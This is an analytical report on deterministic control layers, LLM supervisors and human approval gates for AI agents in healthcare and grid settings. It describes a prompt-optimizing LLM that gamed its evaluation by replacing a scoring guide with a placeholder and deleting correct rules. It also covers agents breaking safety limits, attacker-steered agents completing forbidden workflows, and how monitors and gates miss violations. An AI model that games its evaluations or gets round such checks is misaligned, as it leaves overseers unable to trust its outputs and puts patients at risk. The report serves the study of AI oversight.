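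The researchers asked each model every question six times. Their main measure of consistency is the chance that a model answers all four versions correctly on four tries each, 16 correct answers in all. This is much stricter than ordinary accuracy. If a model answers one question correctly five times out of six, its single-try accuracy is 83%. But only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four of those six tries leave out the wrong answer, so its chance of four correct answers is 33%.

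| Model | Single try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | All 16 tries across four versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five most consistent models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed on all 16 tries. Small gaps between models also grew, with Claude Opus 5.5 trailing GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and 29.4 points on all 16.

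Models are improving quickly on this measure. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7% on all 16 tries, 24 points below its successor. Letting a model reason for longer also helps with text. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score on mathematical and rule-following tasks from 55.1% to 97.5%, but its score on visual tasks only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Visual mistakes made up 73% of all wrong answers, so these results are more worrying for a device that reads photographs of medicine labels than for one that works from a database.

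Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had already made at least one model fail, so their error rates don't apply to everyday work. The results also don't show that people are more reliable. Human volunteers without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but nobody tested them for consistency. The exam does show that a model can score high on a single try and still answer very inconsistently. It is much too small to establish an error rate of 1 in 10,000. Each model gave 3,264 answers, about a ninth of the number needed even if every answer had been right.

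### Repeatable output and statistical monitoring

Another proposed remedy is to make the LLM's output repeatable, but GPT-6.2 Astra was already close to repeatable on this exam. Its scores for "at least one of four" and "all four" attempts correct differ by less than half a percentage point, so it got almost every question either right every time or wrong every time. Neither a deterministic mode nor taking the majority answer from several attempts would fix the errors it made every time.

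Repeatability on one question also reveals little about performance on a similar one. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong. The other three variants together produced only 11 wrong answers. A tester who tried only one of those three would have concluded that the models could do the task.

Zhang found that results depended even more on wording. On an engineering task with contradictory requirements, GPT-4o reached the right answer in 90% of trials when the prompt told it to check for a paradox, and in none without that hint. In another test, Claude Opus 4 broke the same driving-safety limit in all 20 trials after Zhang added distracting material from other fields. Both models are old, and current ones would probably do better. Zhang concludes from these and other simulations that deterministic checks are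 necessary, because every design without them failed. But the results don't rule out that other designs or models could succeed without them.

Statistical monitoring is a more serious alternative. FDA suggested in a 2024 question to its advisory committee that monitoring after sale may be important for generative AI devices "particularly because they are non-deterministic". Monitoring could also supply the missing trials. Twenty hospitals with 100 cases a day each would produce 30,000 cases in 15 days. A shadow deployment, where nobody acts on the outputs, would put no patient at risk. Someone would still have to identify the wrong outputs, but for some tasks the patient's later record would reveal them.

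Affordable testing can therefore bound an LLM's error rate on some tasks. For a frequent task with answers that are easy to check, a company could already test for an average error rate below 1 in 10,000. It could not do this for an emergency that happens at a plant once in ten years. Monitoring a live system usually reveals a dangerous error only after it has happened. For rare situations and deliberate attacks, the bound would have to come from inspecting the model itself, and nobody can yet derive one from an LLM's billions of parameters.

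### Can one non-deterministic component control another?

If rules take a lot of work to write, a company might have a second LLM check the first. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, rejects this approach, arguing that a non-deterministic component "cannot serve as a trustworthy control" for another. The paper's tests deliberately break each rule in a control layer for coding agents and confirm that the layer responds as designed. They do not compare the layer with an LLM supervisor, so the claim that an LLM cannot reliably check another is a design principle rather than a finding.

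A deterministic layer is not always necessary. Level switches fail at random, but engineers rely on them in dangerous tanks because they know roughly how often the switches fail. Engineers can also build a more reliable system from imperfect components if they know how often each component fails and the components don't all fail in the same situations.

LLM supervisors have trouble with both conditions. Suppose an agent proposes something dangerous once in 100 requests, and a supervisor misses 1 in 20 dangerous proposals, whatever their cause. A dangerous action then gets through once in 2,000 requests. Now suppose half of the dangerous proposals come from a weakness that both models share, so the supervisor misses all of those. The rate of dangerous actions becomes:

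1/100 × (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/20) = 0.00525, or about 1 in 190

*Humanity's First Exam* suggests that models often share weaknesses, even when they come from different companies. In families where at least three models failed, the hardest version received 61% of the wrong answers on average, compared with the 43% that Kelly and colleagues would expect if each model's failures fell on a random version. Using a supervisor from a different supplier may therefore help less than buyers hope.

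More testing can't fully compensate for a biased supervisor. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) studied LLMs that grade other systems' answers. On three of four benchmarks, two LLM judges with 30 test items gave more reliable results than one judge with any number of items. On the fourth, a single judge needed 153 items to match two judges with 30. Extra items do not reduce the error from a judge's tendency to favour particular systems. These benchmarks involve ranking answers by quality, which is easier than catching a rare, dangerous answer.

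FDA has left open the possibility of using AI to oversee AI devices. Hall Render reports that the agency asked whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could support monitoring after sale, and acknowledged that these agents would need evaluation too. FDA also discusses using an LLM to judge a device's benchmark answers, and would expect it to meet the same standard of independence as a human judge. Innolitics interprets this to mean that FDA could accept an LLM judge that is independent and qualified.

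Innolitics, which sells help with building such judges, has promoted this idea since 2024. It suggests having experts label 1,000 of 10,000 reports and an LLM judge the rest. Engineers and radiologists would audit the LLM, which would need an acceptance rate above 95%, and a second model would check its work. That would greatly reduce the 2,500 hours of clinician time in the earlier example. But, as with Doctronic's 99% agreement figure, a judge could pass that audit without detecting any dangerous answers if they are rare. To test whether the judge detects them, the experts would have to include many known dangerous answers in the audit.

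*Humanity's First Exam* used an LLM to grade answers, which leaves a related gap. A second LLM reviewed only the answers marked wrong and flagged about 3% of them as possibly acceptable. This audit doesn't measure how often the first LLM let a wrong answer pass, which is the mistake that matters most in a safety supervisor.

FDA mostly addresses how to review outputs after the fact, while Madatha mostly addresses what an agent may do in the first place. An LLM is a reasonable choice for reviewing things that no rule describes well, such as whether a message to a patient sounds coercive. It can also help before an action if a floor rule combines its verdict with the others. The LLM could then send a case to a nurse but could never cancel a referral that the rules required. Its failures would cause delays or leave some dangers undetected, but they would not weaken the written limits.

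### What the layer costs

A control layer enforces its rules even when they don't suit the case. In *Policy-as-Skill*, the controller turned 137 correct decisions into wrong ones. Utah's rule against changing treatment blocks even changes that a patient needs. A designer can loosen the rules, but looser rules also block fewer dangerous actions.

Unnecessary holds also take up reviewers' time. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 proposals, of which 10 are dangerous, and the layer holds all 10 along with 1% of the safe ones. Reviewers then see about 110 cases, and only one in 11 is dangerous. Chevon Rariy, a member of FDA's digital health advisory committee, told Craven that clinicians are already burnt out and that it is unrealistic to ask them to audit every output.

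Somebody also has to write the rules and keep them up to date. In the process Zhang describes, experts first put into words knowledge that they may never have written down. Engineers then test the rules with known valid and invalid examples, and if an invalid example gets through, the rules go back for human review. The organisation then locks the rules, and relaxing one requires a formal decision by a change board.

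Organisations may not maintain the rules in a deterministic layer. Madatha examined 6,145 files that instruct coding agents, from public software projects. About 10% were exact copies of files in unrelated projects, and 58% had only one recorded version. Some of the files were too new to need revision, but even after an adjustment for age, developers changed the files less often than comparable workflow files (0.4 versus 0.6 times a month). A hospital would presumably take more care with a dosing table, but a small hospital that copied its rules from a larger one could still end up with limits that nobody on its staff understands.

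Zhang thinks the rules are worth maintaining because they remain useful when the organisation changes models and may let it run a cheaper model on its own computers. In Zhang's simulations, stronger reasoning could replace the part of the system that stops a model from undoing its earlier corrections, but not the checks themselves, and it made each trial cost at least ten times as much.

A deterministic layer is easiest to justify when the limits it enforces are few and stable, like a maximum dose or a ban on controlled drugs. For an assistant that answers general questions about maintenance, the rules would take a lot of work to write and would probably prevent little harm.

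### Four strengths of "condition"

When a supplier calls a deterministic layer a "condition" of acceptance, it could mean any of four things:

| Strength | Main examples | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | The EU's medical device and AI laws, and the US criterion on independent review of recommendations | Results such as repeatability or reviewability, by any suitable method |
| Condition of one approval | UpDoc's change plan and Utah's prescribing agreements | Deterministic dosing logic for UpDoc's pre-cleared changes, and limits on drugs and tasks in Utah |
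| Official advice | The guidance from CISA and its partners | Limits, logging and a fallback, with no particular design |
| Engineering judgement | The designs of Zhang, Madatha, and Pacella and colleagues | The layer itself |

None of the legal duties in the table explicitly requires a control layer, though a manufacturer may find that adding one is the cheapest way to meet them. Engineers are the main people calling for a control layer, but they can't require anyone to build it. A hospital or utility can require a particular supplier to include one by writing it into the contract.

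Some documents don't fit into the table. In a joint paper, the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators favour simple technology around an AI, but they state that the paper is neither a requirement nor guidance. In its discussion paper on generative AI, FDA only asks questions, though some of them concern existing law. Arnold & Porter notes that FDA considers whether a user knows enough to evaluate an output, and sees this as consistent with the legal criterion on independent review. That criterion is binding regardless of what happens to the discussion paper.

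A condition can also become stronger over time. Covington points out that FDA approved the first predetermined change control plans in 2020, several years before Congress authorised them and FDA issued formal guidance. FDA could likewise extend UpDoc's requirement for deterministic dosing logic to other products, or the requirement could remain a term of one clearance. A company planning a similar insulin product has a practical reason to copy the design, because FDA's reviewers have already accepted it. The company could legally propose a different design, but it would then have to produce the evidence for one that no reviewer has seen.

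## What a deterministic layer does not guarantee

Engineers can set a worst-case limit for a small piece of rule-following software, as the argument for necessity requires, but the limit covers only what the software checks. Pacella and colleagues assume a correct record and policy in the guarantee for their floor rule, and they exclude errors in extracting facts, prompt injection and failures elsewhere in the workflow. A hospital or utility has to deal with each of these in some other way, and some have no reliable remedy yet.

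### A correct calculation from the wrong reading

The rules in the invented insulin example are meant for glucose readings taken before breakfast. Suppose another patient takes 20 units each evening and has had morning readings of 110, 112 and 108 mg/dL, so the dose stays the same. The next day the patient writes, "185, just had breakfast, forgot to check first." The LLM records 185 as an ordinary morning reading. The number is right, but glucose normally rises after a meal, so the reading doesn't belong in the average.

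| Morning | Recorded reading | Average of the last three | New dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 185 (after breakfast) | 135.0 | 22 units |
| 2 | 106 | 133.0 | 24 units |
| 3 | 101 | 130.7 | 26 units |
| 4 | 98 | 101.7 | 26 units |

The wrong reading stays in the average for three days and raises the dose each time, by 30% in all. Every calculation is correct. The dose never reaches the 30-unit cap and no reading falls below 70, so the rules never involve a nurse or a doctor. The dose then stays at 26 units until the average drops below 80, by which time the patient may be close to low blood sugar.

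The range check accepts anything from 20 to 600, so 185 passes. A stricter check could compare each reading with the patient's recent ones and would probably flag a jump from 108 to 185. But it would also flag real rises, for example during an infection, and miss smaller errors that still matter. If the last two readings were 126 and 128, an after-breakfast reading of 150 would be enough to raise the dose.

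Asking the patient to confirm the reading helps only if the software asks the right question. If it asks "Did you mean 185?", the patient will truthfully answer yes and the error will remain. Asking "Did you take this before eating?" would catch the error, as long as the patient reads the question and remembers correctly.

A meter that sends its readings directly removes typing and transcription errors, but it typically sends only a number and a time. A reading taken at 7:40 could be from before or after breakfast, and two people in a household might share the meter. UpDoc's change plan requires data from a new source to match manually entered values exactly, and the 185 would match even if it was taken after breakfast or belonged to someone else.

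The best fix is probably to have the patient fill in this field instead of the LLM, by pressing a button marked "before eating" or "after eating". Some patients will press the wrong button, so the designer should also limit the damage from undetected errors. If the rules allowed only one increase every three days, the wrong reading would have left the average before the next increase was possible, and it would have added two units instead of six.

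### Plausible records that are wrong

Agents that read documents face a similar problem, because a document can be authentic and current but still wrong. Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, tested this at the Charité hospital in Berlin with six LLM agents and a simulated record system. The agents recorded who knew about a scan finding, prepared notes for meetings about cancer patients, and updated the status of follow-up examinations. The researchers wrote 48 cases and made a second version of 43 of them with a plausible falsehood in one outside document. In one case, a transfer letter put a collapsed lung on the wrong side.

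Each agent attempted all 91 versions under three levels of protection, for 1,638 runs in total. The first level had only basic system checks, such as permissions. The second added 11 deterministic rules, which checked, for example, that a cited report existed and was the current version. The third added a second LLM that reviewed whatever passed the rules.

| Protection | Runs with a high-severity error |
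|---|---|
| Basic checks only | 19.4% |
| With deterministic rules | 16.7% |
| With rules and an LLM checker | 13.2% |

The rules lowered the rate of high-severity errors, those that could immediately affect a patient's care, by 2.8 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 6.1 points to an increase of 0.5, so the rules may have had no effect. The choice of agent mattered more. With basic checks only, the best agent made a high-severity error in 7.3% of runs and the worst in 27.1%.

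Even with both protections, 17.4% of the runs with a misleading document ended in a high-severity error. The agents had usually read the document, and 58% of the high-severity false statements they wrote in these runs cited it. A rule that requires a source can't catch those statements. Eminovic and colleagues conclude that the larger remaining risk in clinical documentation may be content that complies with every rule but is wrong.

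The cases were invented, many with a deliberate trap, so the error rates don't apply to a working radiology department. The modest effect of the rules is still informative, because they were written specifically for the agents' tasks.

### Outdated and missing rules

A rule can be correct when an engineer writes it and become dangerous later. Suppose a utility limits a power line to 800 amps and then finds damage that reduces the safe maximum to 600. Until someone updates the limit, the control layer will approve 750 amps every time and log the action as compliant. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, proves that an agent design will always preserve its stated invariants, and warns that the design will enforce a badly specified invariant just as reliably.

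The code around the rules can also fail. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a company's system in which one LLM repeatedly rewrote another's instructions and kept the versions that scored best. A data-loading program labelled contract clauses as compliant whenever a certain phrase was missing from the record, even when the human reviewer had written that the clause broke the rules. The system deleted correct tax rules from the instructions to match the false labels.

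In another case, the LLM replaced an entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The resulting replies were unreadable, so the software gave each one a default score of 3 out of 5. Because 3 was close to the average human score, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the software selected the empty guide as the best version until a person noticed the problem during an audit. The default score was a deterministic fallback like those in a control layer, and nobody had considered how it would affect the results.

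Wahi also found that the instructions allowed the LLM four edits at a time, while the deterministic check rejected anything over two. This mismatch only wasted attempts, but a mismatch between the dose limits in a hospital's policy and its software would be more serious. One defence is to keep each limit in a single place, with a named owner and an expiry date after which the layer holds the action for a person to review.

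#### Cases nobody foresaw

If no rule covers a case, the layer has to reject it or let it through. Eminovic and colleagues chose to reject any claim about a task's status that had no matching rule. In the runs with rules but no LLM checker, 125 of the 196 blocked actions were harmless, and this default caused 63 of those 125 blocks. By contrast, one check in Wahi's system searched for known phrasings of forbidden instructions, so a forbidden instruction in unexpected wording would pass.

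Rejection is the better default for a prescription or a switching order, but unnecessary rejections can leave a task undone. In one run in the radiology study, the checks unnecessarily blocked an agent's summary four times, and the agent finished without saving any summary to the patient's record.

#### Harm by omission

A gate can block a bad action that an agent proposes, but it can't add a required action that the agent leaves out. In one of the Charité cases, a patient had an unexpected blood clot in the lungs, and there was no record that anyone had told the treating doctors. With only basic checks in place, one agent failed to send the required request about it, so there was no proposed action for a gate to examine.

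Sterling's proof has the same limitation. It covers safety, in the technical sense that bad things never happen, but not liveness, the property that good things eventually happen. A layer that refused every request would therefore count as safe.

Designers can turn some omissions into actions that a rule can check. In the radiology study, 55% of high-severity errors arose when the agent reported a task as complete, so a rule could block the completion report until the record shows a call to the ward. In the insulin example, a timer could alert a nurse if no reading has arrived by noon. Both checks work only for duties that somebody has listed in advance.

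### Errors of meaning

Some failures depend on what a text means, so they would remain even with a complete and current set of rules. Wahi catalogues 11 ways that LLM judges and the systems around them failed, and lists three as having no deterministic answer, including "severity misordering" and "semantic-equivalence rigidity".

Severity misordering means ranking a trivial problem above a serious one. In Wahi's example, a contract clause contained a forbidden 36-month term and a stray semicolon. An agent correctly flagged the term, but the LLM judge failed the agent for not flagging the semicolon. In a hospital, a discharge summary might open with a mild vitamin deficiency and mention chest pain in its last line. A rule can confirm that both facts appear and have sources, but to check their order, it would need a ranking of every possible finding for every kind of patient.

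Semantic-equivalence rigidity means rejecting a correct answer because its wording is different. In one case, an agent and a human reviewer agreed that a revenue target didn't belong in a services contract, but they gave different reasons. The judge failed the agent because a standard phrase was missing, and a rule that searched for the phrase would have failed it too. Similar wording can also hide a difference in meaning. After a blurred scan, "no clot seen" may be true when "clot excluded" is not.

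LLM judges can be too lenient. One gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a program that never released memory and would eventually crash, while a human expert gave it 1. Wahi proposes a fixed cap on the score whenever someone verifies a defect of this kind, which could partly correct the leniency, but has not measured how well it works. In the proposed design, an LLM would still have to find the defect.

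Wahi's examples come from contracts and computer code, and all the models belonged to one family, so they are weak evidence of how often such errors would occur in medicine. The underlying difficulty still applies in medicine, because a rule works on recorded fields and words, and these failures concern what the words imply.

In the radiology study, adding an LLM checker reduced high-severity errors by 3.5 percentage points compared with the rules alone (95% interval 0.7 to 6.3). However, with both protections in place, about two-thirds of all blocks were unnecessary. Replacing the small checker with Claude Sonnet 5.5 for two of the agents did not reduce errors further. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, reports that LLM judges perform poorly at detecting hallucinations in clinical summaries.

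A more promising approach is to look for disagreement between sources. If one document puts the collapsed lung on the left and another puts it on the right, ordinary software can detect the conflict once both are in structured fields, although it can't tell which is correct. Eminovic and colleagues suggest flagging such conflicts and requiring the agent to state its uncertainty. This would miss an error if no other document records the same fact, or if somebody has copied the error into all of them.

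### Permitted actions with a forbidden result

Actions that each obey the rules can break them when combined. Sterling gives the example of two agents sharing a budget of $100,000. Agent A can spend $45,000 and agent B $60,000. Each checks only its own purchase against the budget, finds that it fits, and goes ahead, so together they spend $105,000. Database engineers call this fault write skew.

Letting both agents see the running total doesn't fully solve the problem, because if they check it at the same moment, both see that nothing has been spent. The check and the purchase have to happen as one indivisible step, as the use of an approval token does in the Greek grid assistant.

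In Sterling's design, the agents can only propose purchases. A single program that sees the whole budget decides on one proposal at a time. If A's proposal arrives first, the program approves it, leaving $55,000, then rejects B's $60,000 proposal and records which rule the purchase would have broken. If B's arrives first, $40,000 remains and the program rejects A's. Total spending never exceeds $100,000, whatever the agents propose.

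Shared state does not determine which purchase matters more. If A wants office furniture and B wants to replace a failing pump, the furniture is approved and the pump is blocked whenever A's proposal arrives first. The company would need a separate priority rule to prevent this. It could also give each agent its own $50,000 limit, which needs no shared state but would block B's purchase even if A spent nothing.

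The same fault could occur in a power grid. Two maintenance agents might each take one of two parallel lines out of service, after checking that the other line could carry the load. A program that receives both requests can refuse the second.

A single agent can also reach a forbidden result in several steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the detailed invoices into a file, and several steps later it asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted and the recipient is approved, so the request is wrong only because of where the file's data came from.

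One proposed remedy is a monitor that records the origin of every file. In tests with two small LLM agents, on tasks where an attacker tried to steer the agent, the agents carried out a forbidden action in 110 of 240 runs without the monitor's gate and in 13 with it. The agents also completed fewer legitimate tasks with the gate, 206 of 240 compared with 214 without it.

In a separate test, the monitor detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. It detected only 16 when the researchers removed its record of those steps, and 51 when some of the log was missing. The monitor therefore relies on that record, which covers only the events it logs. If an employee pastes the invoices into an email by hand, the monitor has no record of where they came from.

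Prompt injection makes all of these problems harder, because an attacker can look for a combination the designer missed. The misleading documents in the radiology study contained no instructions, so its results don't cover prompt injection. A layer still limits what a manipulated agent can do, and Sterling's proof holds even for proposals written by an attacker. But the attacker can choose any action the layer allows, including one that is harmful in that particular case.

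### What people catch at the approval gate

For most of these problems, designers eventually fall back on asking a person. The evidence on how well this works is mixed.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* was a randomised trial in which doctors who had taken a course on using LLMs diagnosed six cases, with the option of consulting ChatGPT's advice. AI-Rx, a newsletter, reports that half of them received error-free advice, while the others received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group averaged 84.9% and the second 73.3%. The trial was small, with 44 participants according to Veeva's registry listing, *automation bias in physician llm diagnostic reasoning*, but it suggests that training and the freedom to ignore the advice are not enough protection against faulty advice.

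Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

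Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied 46 doctors in dermatology. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an LLM's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong.

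Doctors gave up correct answers more often when the LLM's wrong advice seemed to have support. When a doctor was right and the LLM was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the LLM, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The numbers are small, and the doctors judged the support themselves, so the study can't show that the citations caused the difference. The result is still a concern for medical software in particular, because citing sources is an obvious way to meet FDA's criterion that a clinician can review the basis for a recommendation.

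Other results are more reassuring. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which accuracy fell after AI assistance in 0.6% of observations. In 0.2%, pathologists adopted a wrong AI answer to a patient's detriment, by the study's strict definition. In the dermatology study, the comparable share of right answers turned wrong is 3.1% (23 of 736). Both studies' figures include cases in which the AI was right, so a low figure may mean that the AI rarely erred, not that people resisted its errors.

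#### Approval fatigue

People who approve many requests in a row also tend to stop reading them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call this approval fatigue and argue that long use of automation erodes the skills reviewers need. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both identify approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

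The experiments above may miss much of this effect. Wrong advice was common in them, and the sessions were probably too short for boredom to set in. A control-room operator might see one dangerous request in a month of harmless ones. The unnecessary blocks in the radiology study are worrying for this reason. The agents in that study revised their own blocked actions. If a hospital sent every blocked action to a radiologist instead, about two out of three would be false alarms.

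#### What makes review effective

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the approval screen matters. They split 80 volunteers evenly among four versions of the screen, and each volunteer judged six safe and six unsafe requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
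| The exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the relevant facts. The advantage of organising the facts around the consequence is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference includes zero. Reviewers using each of the two fuller screens let through 7 of the 30 violations that depended on a chain of steps.

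The volunteers came from social media, so trained operators might do better. In the earlier example, a layer held 110 proposals for approval, 10 of them dangerous. At the rates in this study, reviewers would approve five or six of the dangerous proposals when shown a short description and two or three when shown the best screen. If a safety case counts human approval as a protection, the accepting body should therefore ask for a measured detection rate as well as evidence that the approval step exists.

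Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's answer is a common remedy, but it may not be enough. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI if they see its answer before forming their own, yet many of the dermatologists gave up right answers even though they had decided first. Explanations, another common remedy, don't reliably help either. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and showing them visual explanations did not remove the harm.

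Making the advice easier to check is more promising. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. In the insulin example, a nurse who sees only "increase to 22 units" has little to check it against. If the screen also showed the patient's original message next to the recorded reading, the nurse could notice the word "breakfast" in a few seconds.

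Reviewers also need fewer requests and enough time for each. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the software block clear violations and send reviewers the cases where it lacks evidence. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and adding deliberate pauses at important decisions. A hospital could also add known errors to the queue, without letting them reach a patient, to see how many the reviewers catch and when their attention drops.

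### Failures prevented, reduced and untouched

The table assumes that the layer's code works and that the agent has no way around it.

| Failure | Effect of the layer | Condition or remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| An action outside the closed action set | Prevents it | The set itself must contain no unsafe action |
| An action below the policy floor | Prevents it | The record and the policy must be correct |
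| An arithmetic error by the LLM | Prevents it | The formula and its inputs must be right |
| Joint overspending by several agents | Prevents it | One program must decide on all spending, one proposal at a time |
| A plausible but wrong input | Reduces it | Confirmation and comparison with past values miss some errors |
| A forbidden result from permitted steps | Reduces it | The monitor must see every relevant step |
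| A missing action | Reduces it | Somebody must have listed the duty in advance |
| Harm from prompt injection | Reduces it | The attacker can still choose among permitted actions |
| Approval of an unsafe request | Reduces it, by showing reviewers better evidence | Reviewers still miss some, and fatigue may make this worse |
| An outdated or mistaken rule | Leaves it untouched | The layer repeats the mistake in every case |
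| Too much caution by the LLM | Leaves it untouched | A floor sets no upper limit |
| A false statement with a valid source | Leaves it untouched | Software can flag it only if another source disagrees |
| A wrong judgement of what matters most | Leaves it untouched | A person or another model has to judge it |
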